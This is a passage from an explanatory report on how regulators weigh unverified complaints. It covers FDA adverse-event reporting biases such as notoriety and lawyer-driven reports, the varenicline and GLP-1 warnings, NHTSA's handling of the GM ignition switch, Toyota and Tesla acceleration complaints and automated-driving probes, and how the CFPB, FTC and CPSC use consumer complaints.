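| Reports of the event in the alert (61 drug-event pairs) | 2 quarters | −3% | 0% |
| Reports of the event in the alert (61 drug-event pairs) | 4 quarters | −5% | +59% |

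Reports rose no more after real alerts than after sham ones. In the last row they rose significantly less. The most likely explanation is that the year after the sham alert is also the year before the real one. If reports build up before the FDA acts, the build-up counts as an increase after the sham alert and raises the baseline for the real one. Some alerts do follow such a build-up, since 20 of the 100 mentioned reports received since the drug went on sale. The two-quarter comparison doesn't have this overlap and also found no effect, so real alerts probably don't cause a large increase in reports.

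The finding is less secure for moderate effects, because the researchers had no prescription figures and an alert may lead doctors to prescribe a drug less. If half as many people took the drug and each was twice as likely to report a reaction, the count would not change. AdverseEvents, Inc., which has its own platform for analysing FDA reports, employed most of the researchers and paid for the study, so they had an interest in finding the data sound. A conference paper, *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* (2019), also found no overall change after FDA alerts. The reporting odds ratio rose for 14 drugs and fell for 17. The paper's conclusion that over-reporting due to notoriety does not exist in the database goes too far, since the paper also acknowledges that a few alerts had a strong and immediate impact.

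Tippett and Chen (2020), in *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?*, did find an effect in weekly data. Reports on a drug were about 19% higher in the week after an FDA safety action and about 9% higher in the week after any media coverage. Google searches for the drug's name also predicted reports. All these factors together explained only about 4% of the variation. A rise that lasts a week or two would barely show in the six-month totals that Hoffman and colleagues compared, so the two findings are compatible.

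For a few drugs the effect is very large. The supplement by Hoffman and colleagues lists an increase of 177% in reports of blood clots with a contraceptive patch over two quarters, and of 1,022% in reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour with the anti-smoking drug varenicline. Publicity can also affect reports about related products. After the statin cerivastatin was withdrawn, reports of muscle breakdown with other statins increased, which *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* calls a "ripple effect". Many of the older studies that found a strong effect looked at one drug or one class, and researchers may well have chosen those drugs because reporting had visibly changed. An agency therefore has no good reason to discount every report that follows a warning, but it needs to check when the reports arrived.

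### Lawsuits

US law firms and referral companies spend about $114 million a year on television advertisements that seek patients for lawsuits over drugs and medical devices. Tippett and Chen compared the volume of these advertisements with 412,901 reports on 28 groups of drugs in the year to June 2016. More advertising did not predict more reports, even from lawyers. But the study looked for an effect only about a month ahead, and lawyers often file reports months or years after an event. Lawyers filed a median of 0.6% of the reports on each drug, but 68% of those on testosterone. Their testosterone reports arrived in bursts many weeks after advertising peaked.

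*Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source* (2006), a study in the journal *Pediatrics*, used a word search to find reports connected with litigation in the VAERS files available in July 2004. In the later years of the data, litigation accounted for most reports of neuropathy (nerve damage) and overdose, most of those related to thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury, and many reports of autism. Someone who plotted the reports by year could easily have mistaken a rise in reports connected with lawsuits for a rise in harm.

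Companies have their own reasons to blame lawyers for a rise in complaints. Tippett and Chen describe a maker of hip implants that wanted to offer lawyers' advertising as an explanation for a surge of complaints after a recall. In a case about suicide and the drug Neurontin, an expert witness shaded four years on a graph of reports and labelled them "publicity bias", without showing the amount or source of the publicity. The judge excluded the testimony because the shaded years fell outside the relevant period. When a company says that publicity or lawyers prompted the reports about it, that is a factual claim, and an agency should ask for evidence of it too.

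Lawyers' reports can also hide a signal by diluting it, as the headache reports did in the earlier example. Analysts call this *masking*. If a lawsuit about some other side effect adds 600 reports to drug X's original 400, the PRR for event E falls from 5 to 2, which is the usual cut-off, and one more lawsuit report would put it below. The rule based on the reporting odds ratio would still flag event E, since the lower end of the 95% interval is about 1.3, but the signal would look much less urgent.

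*Effect of Lawyer-Submitted Reports on Signals of Disproportional Reporting* (Rogers, Sarpatwari and colleagues, 2019) looked for masking in three known side effects: birth defects with the acne drug isotretinoin, and muscle breakdown with the statins atorvastatin and rosuvastatin. Isotretinoin and atorvastatin had both drawn major lawsuits over other alleged side effects. Lawyers' reports lowered the PRR for atorvastatin from 18.0 to 15.4 in 2015 and for isotretinoin from 2.2 to 1.9 in 2013, but had little effect for rosuvastatin. All three side effects still met the study's definition of a signal, and Rogers and colleagues concluded that lawyers' reports had not meaningfully distorted the signals.

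Monica Muñoz and Gerald Dal Pan of the FDA replied that litigation reports can distort safety signals. They screened the FDA's whole database with and without those reports (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals*). Of 209,198 statistical signals, 90% appeared in both screens. About 4%, or roughly 8,000, appeared only without the litigation reports, and kidney problems were the most common events in this group. That would fit the lawsuits claiming that heartburn drugs such as Prilosec damage the kidneys, since reports from those lawsuits could mask kidney signals for other drugs, as the statin reports did for venlafaxine.

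Both groups can be right, because they asked about different drugs and different signals. If a share $f$ of a drug's reports comes from a lawsuit about another event, then, leaving aside changes in the comparison group,

$$\text{PRR}_{\text{with lawsuit}} = (1-f) \times \text{PRR}_{\text{without}}$$

For atorvastatin the reduction was about 14%, which matters little when the ratio is 18. For metoclopramide, a drug that speeds up the emptying of the stomach, Muñoz and Dal Pan classified 65% of 27,918 reports as litigation-related. If all of those reports concerned one side effect, any other side effect would need a ratio of at least 5.7 with them excluded to reach 2 with them included. Rogers and colleagues tested well-established side effects, but an agency relies on screening to find new ones, which often start with few reports and modest ratios.

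The finding of little distortion also depends on the threshold. Rogers and colleagues counted a signal if there were at least three reports and the lower end of the PRR's 95% interval was 1 or more. Under the common rule that the PRR must be at least 2, masking would have removed isotretinoin's signal for birth defects, a well-known danger of the drug, by lowering the PRR from 2.2 to 1.9. According to *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, however, important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects events that people rarely report. An agency is least likely to have other evidence about those events.

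Removing lawyers' reports from the FDA's database, which records the reporter's occupation, could leave in some reports that law firms solicited. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* points out that solicited reports can also arrive through patients or manufacturers, so the number coded as coming from lawyers is only a minimum. The study instead repeated its analysis using only reports from health professionals. A signal passed if it still met all the statistical criteria and its reporting odds ratio was at least half the original.

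This stricter test can discard real information. *Impact of Reporter Type on Signal Detection of Cancer Therapy-Induced Alopecia* examined the chemotherapy drug docetaxel, whose manufacturer faces lawsuits over permanent hair loss. The drug's ratio for hair loss was exceptionally high across all reports but far lower among reports from health professionals. The paper presents this as strong evidence that reporter bias inflated the signal. It also suggests that doctors watching for life-threatening reactions may pay less attention to hair loss, which would make patients' reports the better source. The US label for docetaxel has mentioned cases of permanent hair loss since 2015, so the lawsuits amplified a concern that already had some basis.

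### Varenicline

The FDA's warning about varenicline, which Pfizer sells as Chantix, rested on reports of problems that are common even without the drug. The agency approved varenicline in May 2006 to help people stop smoking. Reports of depression, hostility and suicidal behaviour followed, and in November 2007 the FDA announced that it was looking into them. Reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour then rose more than elevenfold within two quarters. In 2009 the FDA required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind.

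By the end of 2012 varenicline had 56,683 reports, more than twice as many as any other drug in Hoffman and colleagues' study of the Weber effect. Late paperwork contributed to this total. In a single quarter the FDA received about 26,000 reports of earlier reactions that had not reached it through the proper channel. A chart of reports by date of receipt would have shown a sudden surge, though the reactions had happened over a much longer period.

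People who stop smoking often become irritable, anxious or depressed without taking any drug, and smokers already have a raised risk of suicide. Reports therefore could not separate the effect of varenicline from the effect of quitting. The FDA required the manufacturers of varenicline and bupropion, another anti-smoking drug, to run a trial that could separate the two. The trial, EAGLES, randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. About half had a history of psychiatric illness. Anthenelli and colleagues published the results in the *Lancet* in 2016.

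| Treatment | Moderate or severe psychiatric events, no psychiatric history | The same, with psychiatric history | Not smoking in weeks 9 to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varenicline | 1.3% | 6.5% | 21.8% |
| Bupropion | 2.2% | 6.7% | 16.2% |
| Nicotine patch | 2.5% | 5.2% | 15.7% |
| Placebo | 2.4% | 4.9% | 9.4% |

Among people with no psychiatric history, those on varenicline had fewer events than those on placebo. The placebo rate also shows why the many reports proved so little. At that rate, about 24,000 of every million such smokers would have a psychiatric event of this kind while trying to quit without an active drug. If they had been taking varenicline, many would have blamed it.

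The result was less reassuring for people with a psychiatric history. Varenicline users had 1.6 percentage points more events than placebo users, and the 95% interval ran from 0.4 points fewer to 3.6 points more, so a modest increase in risk remains possible. In December 2016 the FDA (2016) concluded that the risk was "lower than previously suspected" but still present, especially for people in treatment for mental illness. It removed the boxed warning but kept a less prominent one (Perrone, 2016, *US drops bold warning from anti-smoking pills Chantix, Zyban*). European regulators had already dropped their own warning because of the same trial.

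Some smokers may have lost their best chance of quitting because of the warning. Based on the EAGLES results, for every 100 people whom the warning led to use a patch instead of varenicline, about six fewer would have stayed off cigarettes in weeks 9 to 24. For every 100 it led to try quitting without a drug, about 12 fewer would have. The number of people it put off varenicline is much harder to estimate. Pfizer's worldwide sales of the drug fell from $883 million in 2007 to $700 million in 2009, but some of that decline came before the boxed warning, and sales also depend on prices and the economy. No reliable total exists for the smokers who failed to quit, or died, as a result of the warning.

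The FDA had good reason to investigate, and a provisional warning was defensible while nobody knew the answer. The main problem was that the boxed warning stayed in place for seven years before a trial tested it.

### GLP-1 drugs

Regulators faced a similar question in 2023 about GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide (Ozempic and Wegovy), which treat diabetes and obesity. After Iceland's medicines agency passed on reports of suicidal thoughts and thoughts of self-harm, EMA's safety committee began a review that July and was soon examining about 150 reports. As with varenicline, millions of people were taking the drugs, news coverage was intense, and depression is common among people with the conditions they treat.

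This time regulators already had large trials and health records to compare with the reports. The FDA said in January 2024 that its preliminary evaluation had found no evidence that the drugs caused suicidal thoughts or actions, though it could not rule out a small risk. In April, nine months after starting its review, EMA's committee concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link.

A statistical signal still appeared in the reports. In August 2024, Schoretsanitis and colleagues published an analysis of the World Health Organization's database in *JAMA Network Open* that found a reporting odds ratio of 1.45 for suicidal thoughts with semaglutide. Their data ran to the end of August 2023, so it included reports from the first weeks of publicity about the European review.

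The weight-loss versions of GLP-1 drugs already carried a US warning about suicidal thoughts, which the FDA had based on experience with older weight-loss medicines. The agency later pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials of GLP-1 drugs, with 107,910 patients, and found no increase in risk. In January 2026 it asked the manufacturers to remove the warning.

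## What happened when vehicle regulators acted on owner complaints, and when they did not?

It took a large trial to find out how far varenicline caused the problems people blamed on it. Complaints about cars are often easier to check, because investigators can inspect the vehicle and most newer cars record what the driver and the car did just before a crash. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls of unsafe vehicles, has still had mixed results with complaints. It missed a deadly defect that several owners had described accurately. It also spent a year examining more than 200 complaints about an alleged defect, which the cars' records contradicted.

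### From 75,267 complaints to 88 investigations

Anyone can complain to NHTSA through its website or hotline. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes how its Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) narrows these complaints down in stages. Staff in the division responsible for a manufacturer read new complaints about its vehicles every day. They also review what the manufacturer must report, such as claims of death or injury and counts of warranty repairs. If they suspect a pattern, they score it for severity and frequency, and senior staff decide whether to open a formal investigation. An investigation usually starts with a *preliminary evaluation*, which ODI aims to finish in 120 days. A more thorough *engineering analysis* may follow, and then a recall.

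In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 complaints, judged that 32,482 involved issues needing further review, and had 88 formal investigations. That is about one investigation for every 855 complaints, but the complaints that didn't lead to an investigation were not necessarily unfounded.

NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls that year, 11 for each investigation. The agency says manufacturers often agree to a recall after informal discussions, making an investigation unnecessary. This explanation makes the agency look good, and the figures don't show how many recalls began with a complaint, since carmakers also find defects themselves. But NHTSA clearly never formally investigated most of the defects that led to recalls.

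On November 13, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after 701 complaints about Honda and Acura engines that failed to restart after switching off automatically at a stop. The same day, it opened another after only five reports of magnetic chest clips on child car seats breaking into small pieces. At least one child had put a piece in their mouth.

The number of investigations also reflects what the agency chooses to pursue. After a scandal over ignition switches, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) audited these choices. It reported in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) that officials preferred cases likely to end in a recall, and that about 70% of investigations in 2011 and 2012 did. One division chief feared that opening cases that did not end in a recall could hurt the office's credibility with manufacturers. ODI turned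 down a proposal to investigate failing headlamps, backed by about 400 complaints, partly because it doubted that a recall would follow. It rejected another about sudden loss of power steering, despite more than 1,000 complaints, because it considered the hazard minimal. An agency that investigates mainly when it expects a recall will have few false positives, but it will miss more real defects.

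More staff did not lead to more investigations. ODI grew from 54 to 88 employees between 2016 and 2021, according to DOT OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). It opened about 18 preliminary evaluations and five engineering analyses a year before and early in this growth, and about 17 and four a year afterwards. Most of the 88 investigations in 2019 were therefore probably of other types, such as reviews of petitions and earlier recalls.

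The investigations were also slow. Of 27 that the auditors sampled from 2018 and 2019, 26 missed their deadlines, and the preliminary evaluations had been open for 617 days on average. Of 182 possible defects under review when the auditors looked, 74 had no priority score. The auditors then followed the ten with the highest scores. More than eight months later, ODI was still reviewing five of them, including three in its most serious category, and had not opened investigations.

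Newer figures are less complete. The law firm Sidley Austin's *Open for Business* (2025) counted 28 new investigations from mid-March to the end of November 2025, compared with 21 in the same period of 2024. The agency was losing staff at the time, as Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025) reported in July, though the transportation secretary said the department had cut no safety-critical staff. It is unclear whether fewer people can keep up this pace. Outside scrutiny has also been limited, and DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists no audits of NHTSA between October 2025 and March 2026.

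### The General Motors ignition switch

The ignition switch in several small General Motors (GM) cars could slip out of the "run" position when the driver's knee touched the keys. The engine then stopped, and the driver lost power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

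NHTSA had received accurate descriptions of the fault more than ten years earlier. In September 2003 the driver of a Saturn Ion complained that the engine had shut off three times when a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. ODI's contractors filed the complaint under "Unknown or Other" and headlight switches. In June 2005 the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt sent the agency a letter she had written to GM. Her car had shut off three times on the road, and a service manager had reproduced the fault by hitting her keychain with his knee.

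These complaints were much stronger evidence than their number suggests. Engines stall for many reasons, but few would lead unconnected owners to mention a knee and a key ring. Such a complaint was therefore much more likely if the cars had the fault than if they did not. The dealer's test also confirmed the fault in one car.

The ignition defect's more serious consequence, that air bags could fail to deploy, was harder to recognise because complaints about stalled engines and complaints about failed air bags seemed to describe different problems. A Wisconsin state trooper connected them in February 2007 while reconstructing a fatal Chevrolet Cobalt crash in which the air bags had not inflated. The trooper found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalt ignitions turning off, and reported that the switch in the crashed car had apparently been in the "accessory" position, which prevented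 the air bags from deploying. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that two employees of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation reviewed the trooper's report that year without noting this connection.

In September 2007 an ODI screener proposed an investigation into air bags in the Cobalt and Ion, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel rejected it in November and did not record why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had blamed unfastened seat belts and cars leaving the road. The auditors described this reasoning as a flawed understanding of air bags. NHTSA's head of enforcement had asked ODI to quickly learn as much as it could. The screener who was supposed to monitor the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over.

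Complaint statistics made the wrong decision look reasonable. An air-bag investigator told the panel that the two models drew air-bag complaints at about the same rate as similar cars. In 2010 a screener considered proposing the investigation again but didn't because the rate was falling. When ODI compared 22 models in 2011, the Cobalt ranked 15th in consumer complaints but fourth in deaths and second in injuries reported by manufacturers. This may be because people who die in a crash can't complain, and their relatives may not know that an air bag should have inflated.

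ODI's screening was also weak by the time of the audit. In 2014 it received nearly 78,000 complaints, or roughly 330 each working day, and one employee read them all first. He spent about half his day on other work, so he had around 44 seconds for each complaint. He sent about 10% to more specialised screeners and set the rest aside. He estimated that 50% to 75% of complaints blamed the wrong part of the car, and that about a quarter contained too little information to tell whether a safety problem existed.

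ODI introduced this filter in October 2010, nearly three years after the panel's decision, so it can't explain why ODI first missed the defect. In 2007 staff already had the trooper's report, a special crash investigation that raised the same possibility, and crash data showing the switch in the wrong position, but none of them understood how the switch affected the air bags. The filter did make matters worse later. Between a change in record-keeping in 2013 and the recall, ODI received 926 complaints about the affected cars, and the first screener forwarded only 27. Eleven of those alleged that front air bags had failed, but the specialists saw either no trend worth pursuing or only a minimal hazard.

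### Toyota

Drivers who complained that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves were right about some defects, though probably mistaken about the cause of many of the crashes. In August 2009 an off-duty California highway patrol officer and three members of his family died near San Diego when a floor mat trapped the accelerator of a borrowed Lexus, a Toyota brand, and the car sped out of control. Another customer who had borrowed the same car a few days earlier had told the dealer about the mat.

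That autumn, Toyota announced a recall of about 3.8 million vehicles over floor mats. In January 2010 it recalled 2.3 million because the accelerator pedal itself could stick. Both defects were mechanical and real. In 2014 Toyota admitted that it had misled customers about them and agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation.

Complaints increased sharply with the recalls, news coverage and hearings in Congress. In mid-February 2010, NHTSA's database contained complaints attributing 34 deaths since 2000 to sudden acceleration in Toyotas. By late May the number of deaths was 89, and the agency had more than 6,200 complaints in total. The death count rose because relatives and others were reporting crashes from earlier years, some of which may well have involved a real defect.

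Many people suspected the electronic throttle, in which sensors and software replace the cable between the pedal and the engine. NHTSA asked NASA engineers to examine it, and both agencies published their findings in February 2011. The engineers found no electronic fault that could explain the large, uncontrolled accelerations in the complaints. NHTSA had also checked the recorders in 58 Toyotas whose drivers blamed sudden acceleration for a crash, and 35 showed no braking. These drivers most likely pressed the accelerator when they meant to press the brake.

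The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, announced that there was no electronic cause. But NASA's engineers wrote that their failure to find a fault did not vindicate the system, because it was too complex for anyone to test every interaction. DOT OIG, which had begun its own audit in February 2010 after complaints surged, concluded that NHTSA had followed its procedures on unintended acceleration but that the procedures needed improvement (Automotive Fleet, 2011).

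Critics answered the agencies with two technical arguments, one of which concerned tin whiskers, hair-thin growths of metal that can cause a short circuit. NASA had found them in the pedal sensor of a car whose owner had complained, and researchers at the University of Maryland found more in the sensor of a 2002 Camry. These findings showed a possible fault in an older type of pedal, but not that the fault had caused the crashes.

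Michael Barr, a software expert for people suing Toyota, had longer access to the source code than NASA's engineers. He testified that corrupted memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle while the throttle was open. NASA had believed that the memory could detect such errors, but Barr said that the 2005 Camry's could not. His analysis weakened the claim that the software was safe, but it did not show how often the failure happened, if it ever did, or explain why a driver in such a car would fail to brake. Critics replied that the cars' data recorders might be wrong, since they depended on the same electronics.

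In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard Barr's evidence in a case about a 2005 Camry that crashed in 2007, injuring the driver and killing her passenger. The jury found Toyota responsible and awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages. The jury only had to decide whether a defect had more likely than not caused this one crash, where skid marks suggested that the driver had tried to stop. The verdict therefore casts doubt on NHTSA's conclusion for that car, but it doesn't establish what happened in thousands of others.

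### The Tesla acceleration petitions

Anyone may petition NHTSA to look for a defect, and the agency must grant or deny the request. In December 2019 Brian Sparks, an investor betting that Tesla's share price would fall, asked it to recall every Model S, Model X and Model 3 made since 2013. He eventually cited 232 complaints of sudden acceleration, including 203 reports of crashes, and argued that their number alone indicated a severe fault.

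NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2021), the notice that closed the case, reports that investigators checked this claim by reviewing 217 crashes, including 14 that Sparks had not cited, which they added from the complaint database.

| Evidence on the crash | Number of crashes |
|---|---|
| Investigators reviewed recorder data, Tesla's logs or video | 118 |
| No data available | 80 |
| Investigators did not obtain the data | 19 |

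NHTSA found that the car had responded properly to the pedals in every sudden-acceleration crash with data. In 97% of the sudden-acceleration crashes it reviewed, the driver had pressed the accelerator to at least 85% of its range. In 90% the driver had not braked, and in the other 10% the driver had braked less than a second before impact. Most of the crashes happened in car parks and driveways, where a driver would expect to slow down. NHTSA concluded that the drivers had pressed the wrong pedal and denied the petition in January 2021.

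The drivers may have been sincere. One reported that she had stopped outside her garage, waiting for the door to open, when the car surged forward. Video showed that the car had never stopped moving, and the log recorded the accelerator going from 0% to 88% in about a second. Someone who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will feel the car speed up when they think they are braking, so they will file the same complaint as the owner of a defective car. Because both explanations predict that complaint, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a hundred more like it add little evidence of a defect.

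Investigators found no vehicle faults in the 118 crashes, but these were not a random sample of all the crashes. If they had been, the finding would imply, with 95% confidence, that faults caused less than about 2.5% of the total. Investigators did not obtain data for most of the crashes reported after they had opened the case, and 80 crashes had no available data. NHTSA nevertheless attributed the crashes in the petition generally to driver error. That is the best explanation, but it is an inference for the other 99 crashes, almost half of the total.

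The logs also came from Tesla and recorded the pedal through the car's own sensors, which raises the same objection that critics made about Toyota. NHTSA answered it more thoroughly this time. Investigators compared sources and examined the design, which has two independent pedal sensors and a separate processor to check them. They also requested repair histories for 204 of the cars. Only two histories showed a fault in the relevant parts, and neither fault could explain sudden acceleration.

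These checks mattered because one of the recording systems contained errors. Crash reports for some Model 3s showed acceleration with the wrong sign, so a car that was speeding up appeared to be slowing down. Ronald Belt, whose analysis Sparks submitted, had used such a report to argue that a faulty brake-light switch could turn the brake pedal into an accelerator, but the car's speed and the video contradicted his argument.

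In a later petition, in March 2023, Costas Lakafossis accepted that drivers press the wrong pedal but argued that Tesla's controls differ from a petrol car's in ways that make this mistake more likely. Many electric cars slow down when the driver lifts a foot off the accelerator, so drivers rarely need the brake. He wanted Tesla to add a system that would make drivers take their foot off the pedals occasionally and press the brake before stopping completely.

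NHTSA denied this petition on March 18, 2026, three years after receiving it, although its regulations allow 120 days. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the decision removed the immediate risk of a recall of about 2.26 million Teslas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) gives the agency's reasons: most makers of electric cars use this kind of braking, investigators found only a handful of possibly relevant collisions, and the cars in them had responded properly to their drivers. The agency also knew of no evidence that the proposed system would have prevented such crashes.

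These reasons justify denying the request but don't fully answer Lakafossis's argument. Even if a design encourages mistakes, the log will still show that the car did what its driver told it to do. Tesla's design works the same way as other electric cars', but it could still be less safe than a petrol car's. Testing that would require comparing how often drivers press the wrong pedal in each type of car, allowing for age, experience and miles driven. In the earlier case, about 51% of the crashes happened in a driver's first six months with the car, which may point to a problem with unfamiliar controls. But Tesla's sales were growing quickly, so many of its drivers were new, and the figure means little without knowing how many.

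### Complaints about automated driving

An owner's complaint about driver-assistance software may concern how the software controlled the car while the owner was responsible for supervising it. NHTSA has opened some investigations into these systems with much more evidence than others.

| Alleged problem | What NHTSA had at the start | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas braking suddenly for no reason | 354 complaints | Investigation opened February 2022; no recall from it in the first three years |
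| Tesla's Full Self-Driving breaking traffic laws | 44 complaints and 14 company or media reports | Preliminary evaluation opened October 2025; still open in March 2026 |
| Full Self-Driving failing in poor visibility | Four crash reports from Tesla, no owner complaints | Upgraded to engineering analysis in March 2026 |
| Waymo robotaxis passing stopped school buses | One media report, no complaints | Recall in December 2025; review of the remedy opened November 2026 |
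| Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones | A petition with three videos | Petition under review since October 2026 |

Drivers easily notice sudden braking, but it is hard for anyone else to detect because it usually leaves no damage. NHTSA had received the 354 complaints over nine months, and by May 2022 it had 758. Some of the increase probably came from publicity about the investigation.

Despite its name, Full Self-Driving requires a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) opened the case on traffic violations, which covers about 2.9 million cars. Three of the 44 complaints involved a crash, compared with 11 of the 14 company and media reports. Most of the complaints described cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane without hitting anything. Crash reports would not have captured these events, so in this case complaints gave the agency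 a chance to act before people were hurt.

NHTSA also found a good way to test the allegation, because several incidents had happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. The agency's work with the state police and transport authority indicated that the problem might be repeatable. A software fault could easily cause incidents to cluster at one set of traffic lights, while pedal errors would be unlikely to. Tesla has since acted to address the problem there.

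By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for logs and video of each incident and for the number of miles driven with Full Self-Driving switched on. Tesla requested an extension in January because its keyword search had returned thousands of irrelevant records and 8,313 still needed manual review, according to NHTSA (2026). The agency gave it until February 23. In March, Electrek listed the investigation as one of three open federal inquiries into Full Self-Driving.

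NHTSA opened, without any owner complaints, an investigation into how Tesla's self-driving software handles poor visibility. Drivers can see that a car has run a red light, but they may not know that glare has blinded its cameras. The agency relied on the reports that carmakers must file about crashes involving such software. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists nine crashes identified by March 2026, one of them fatal. In those the agency had reviewed, the software had not detected the conditions or had not warned the driver until immediately before impact. NHTSA upgraded the case, which now covers about 3.2 million Teslas, according to CarPro's *Feds Upgrade Probe Of Tesla Self-Driving System* (2026).

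The number of such crashes is uncertain, because Tesla said that limits in its data had prevented it from identifying them consistently. Outsiders know even less, because the federal records are redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the additional deaths in those records but questioned how much the public can learn from them. A crash that happened while the software was on was not necessarily caused by it.

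For driverless vehicles, NHTSA has acted on even less. It opened the Waymo case based on a media report, with no crash and no complaint, as Sidley noted. Waymo recalled its software within two months. Video makes such a quick response easier to defend, since anyone can see a car pass a bus with its lights flashing. The petition about Tesla's robotaxis also relies on video, but it alleges speeding, so investigators must also establish how fast the car was going and whether the school-zone limit applied at that hour.

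In November 2026 NHTSA reported that most of the Waymo incidents it had identified took place after the company had updated every affected vehicle under the recall. This doesn't prove that the update had no effect, because more people were watching for such incidents by then, but it was enough for NHTSA to begin a review of the remedy. The agency had opened a similar review in October, after five owners complained that the rear-view cameras in their Ford Mavericks still froze after the recall repair. Five complaints would be weak evidence of a new defect in a popular car, but Ford had already acknowledged this defect, so the complaints only had to raise doubts about the repair.

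## What do consumer agencies do with complaints they have not checked?

NHTSA can ask for a car's data or take the car apart. Agencies that receive complaints about banks, scams or household goods often have only the customer's account and perhaps the company's reply, and they rarely try to work out who is right. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sends most complaints to the companies they concern. The FTC pools the complaints it receives for investigators, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) publishes the ones it receives.

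### What each agency checks

The CFPB oversees lenders, debt collectors and credit bureaus, which record how people repay their debts. It received about 6,635,400 complaints in 2025 and sent 90% of them to companies, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). A company has 15 days to reply, or 60 if it needs longer. For about 5.4 million complaints, companies confirmed a commercial relationship with the person and replied with an explanation or some form of relief. They returned another 540,800, mostly because they suspected fraud. One credit bureau made more than 90% of the returns for suspected fraud.

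Confirming that someone is a customer shows that the complaint is probably about the right company, but not that the company did anything wrong. An AI company could run the same check against its account records, but the check would not help much with a complaint like the one from Utah, which the user's mother wrote.

The company's reply is also weak evidence of whether a complaint is true. In 2025 companies closed 37% of complaints with non-monetary relief, such as correcting a record, and under 1% with money. But a bank may refund a small fee because disputing it would cost more. Companies also interpreted "non-monetary relief" differently, as the CFPB acknowledged in June 2026, so their relief rates may not be comparable.

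The FTC does less checking. Its database, Consumer Sentinel, combines complaints made to the FTC with those from other agencies and private groups, and federal, state and local investigators can search it. Nobody routinely contacts the company first, so the database includes some complaints that name the wrong company. FedScoop found that some people who complained about Elon Musk's company xAI had confused it with cryptocurrency services.

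Consumers, doctors, child-care providers and government agencies can use SaferProducts.gov, the website of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), to report that a product has caused harm or could cause it. They must declare that the report is true as far as they know. The CPSC normally sends the report to the manufacturer within five working days and publishes it ten working days later. As McGuireWoods' *Fourth Circuit Sets Precedent CPSIA Database Disclosure* (2014) explains, the manufacturer can object that the report is confidential or "materially inaccurate". An error is material if it could affect a reasonable consumer's decisions about the product, and the manufacturer has to prove that the report contains such an error.

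| | CFPB | FTC | CPSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before use | The company says whether the person is a customer | None as a rule | Staff check that the report is complete; the manufacturer can object |
| What the public sees | Company, product, issue and type of reply; also the customer's account until August 2026 | Totals and trends | The report, the product's name and any comment from the manufacturer |
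| What usually follows | The company replies to the customer | Investigators may use it to choose targets | Shoppers can read it; staff may investigate |

Both the CFPB and the CPSC rely on the company named in a complaint to find mistakes in it. The company has good reason to point out errors that make it look worse, but little reason to mention that a customer has understated the harm.

### *Company Doe v. Public Citizen*

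One manufacturer's objection led to a court case about how much a published report must establish. A local government agency had told the CPSC that an infant's death was linked to the company's product. The CPSC removed errors that the company pointed out, according to the First Amendment Coalition. It still planned to publish the revised report, so the company sued in October 2011 to stop it. The company also asked the federal district court in Maryland to seal the case and let it sue as "Company Doe", since an open lawsuit would reveal what it was trying to keep off the website.

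The judge ruled for the company in July 2012, after nine months of closed proceedings. He found the report materially inaccurate because it failed to link the product to the harm. The court apparently relied on an expert, but the public version of the opinion concealed the expert's name and testimony (Consumer Federation of America, 2012).

The CPSC dropped its appeal, but three consumer groups, including Public Citizen, continued their own appeal against the secrecy. In April 2014 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ruled that sealing the case had violated the public's First Amendment right of access to court records, and that the company should not have been allowed to use a pseudonym. The company then identified itself as Ergobaby, which makes baby carriers.

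The result satisfied neither side. Far more people probably learned about the allegation from the lawsuit than would have found it on SaferProducts.gov. But the CPSC could not publish the report because the appeal left that part of the judgment in place, as a lawyer for the manufacturers' association stressed in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Silverman Comments on Ruling Unsealing Records in Challenge to Public Listing* (2014).

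The appeals court therefore never decided how strong a link between product and harm a report must show. A strict standard would exclude most useful reports, because parents and doctors can seldom prove the cause of an injury when they report it. But a loose standard would let the CPSC publish a report linking a carrier to a child's death just because the child was in it. The district court's ruling does not bind other courts, so a manufacturer could make the same argument in another court and lose.

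### Should agencies publish unverified complaints?

The CFPB had a similar argument with lenders for over ten years. From 2015 it published customers' own accounts of their problems, called *narratives*, with the customers' consent and with personal details removed. Companies objected from the start that unverified narratives would unfairly damage their reputations. As Cobalt Intelligence's *CFPB pulls 3M complaint narratives* (2026) points out, the CFPB adopted the policy without a formal rulemaking, so it could also end it without one.

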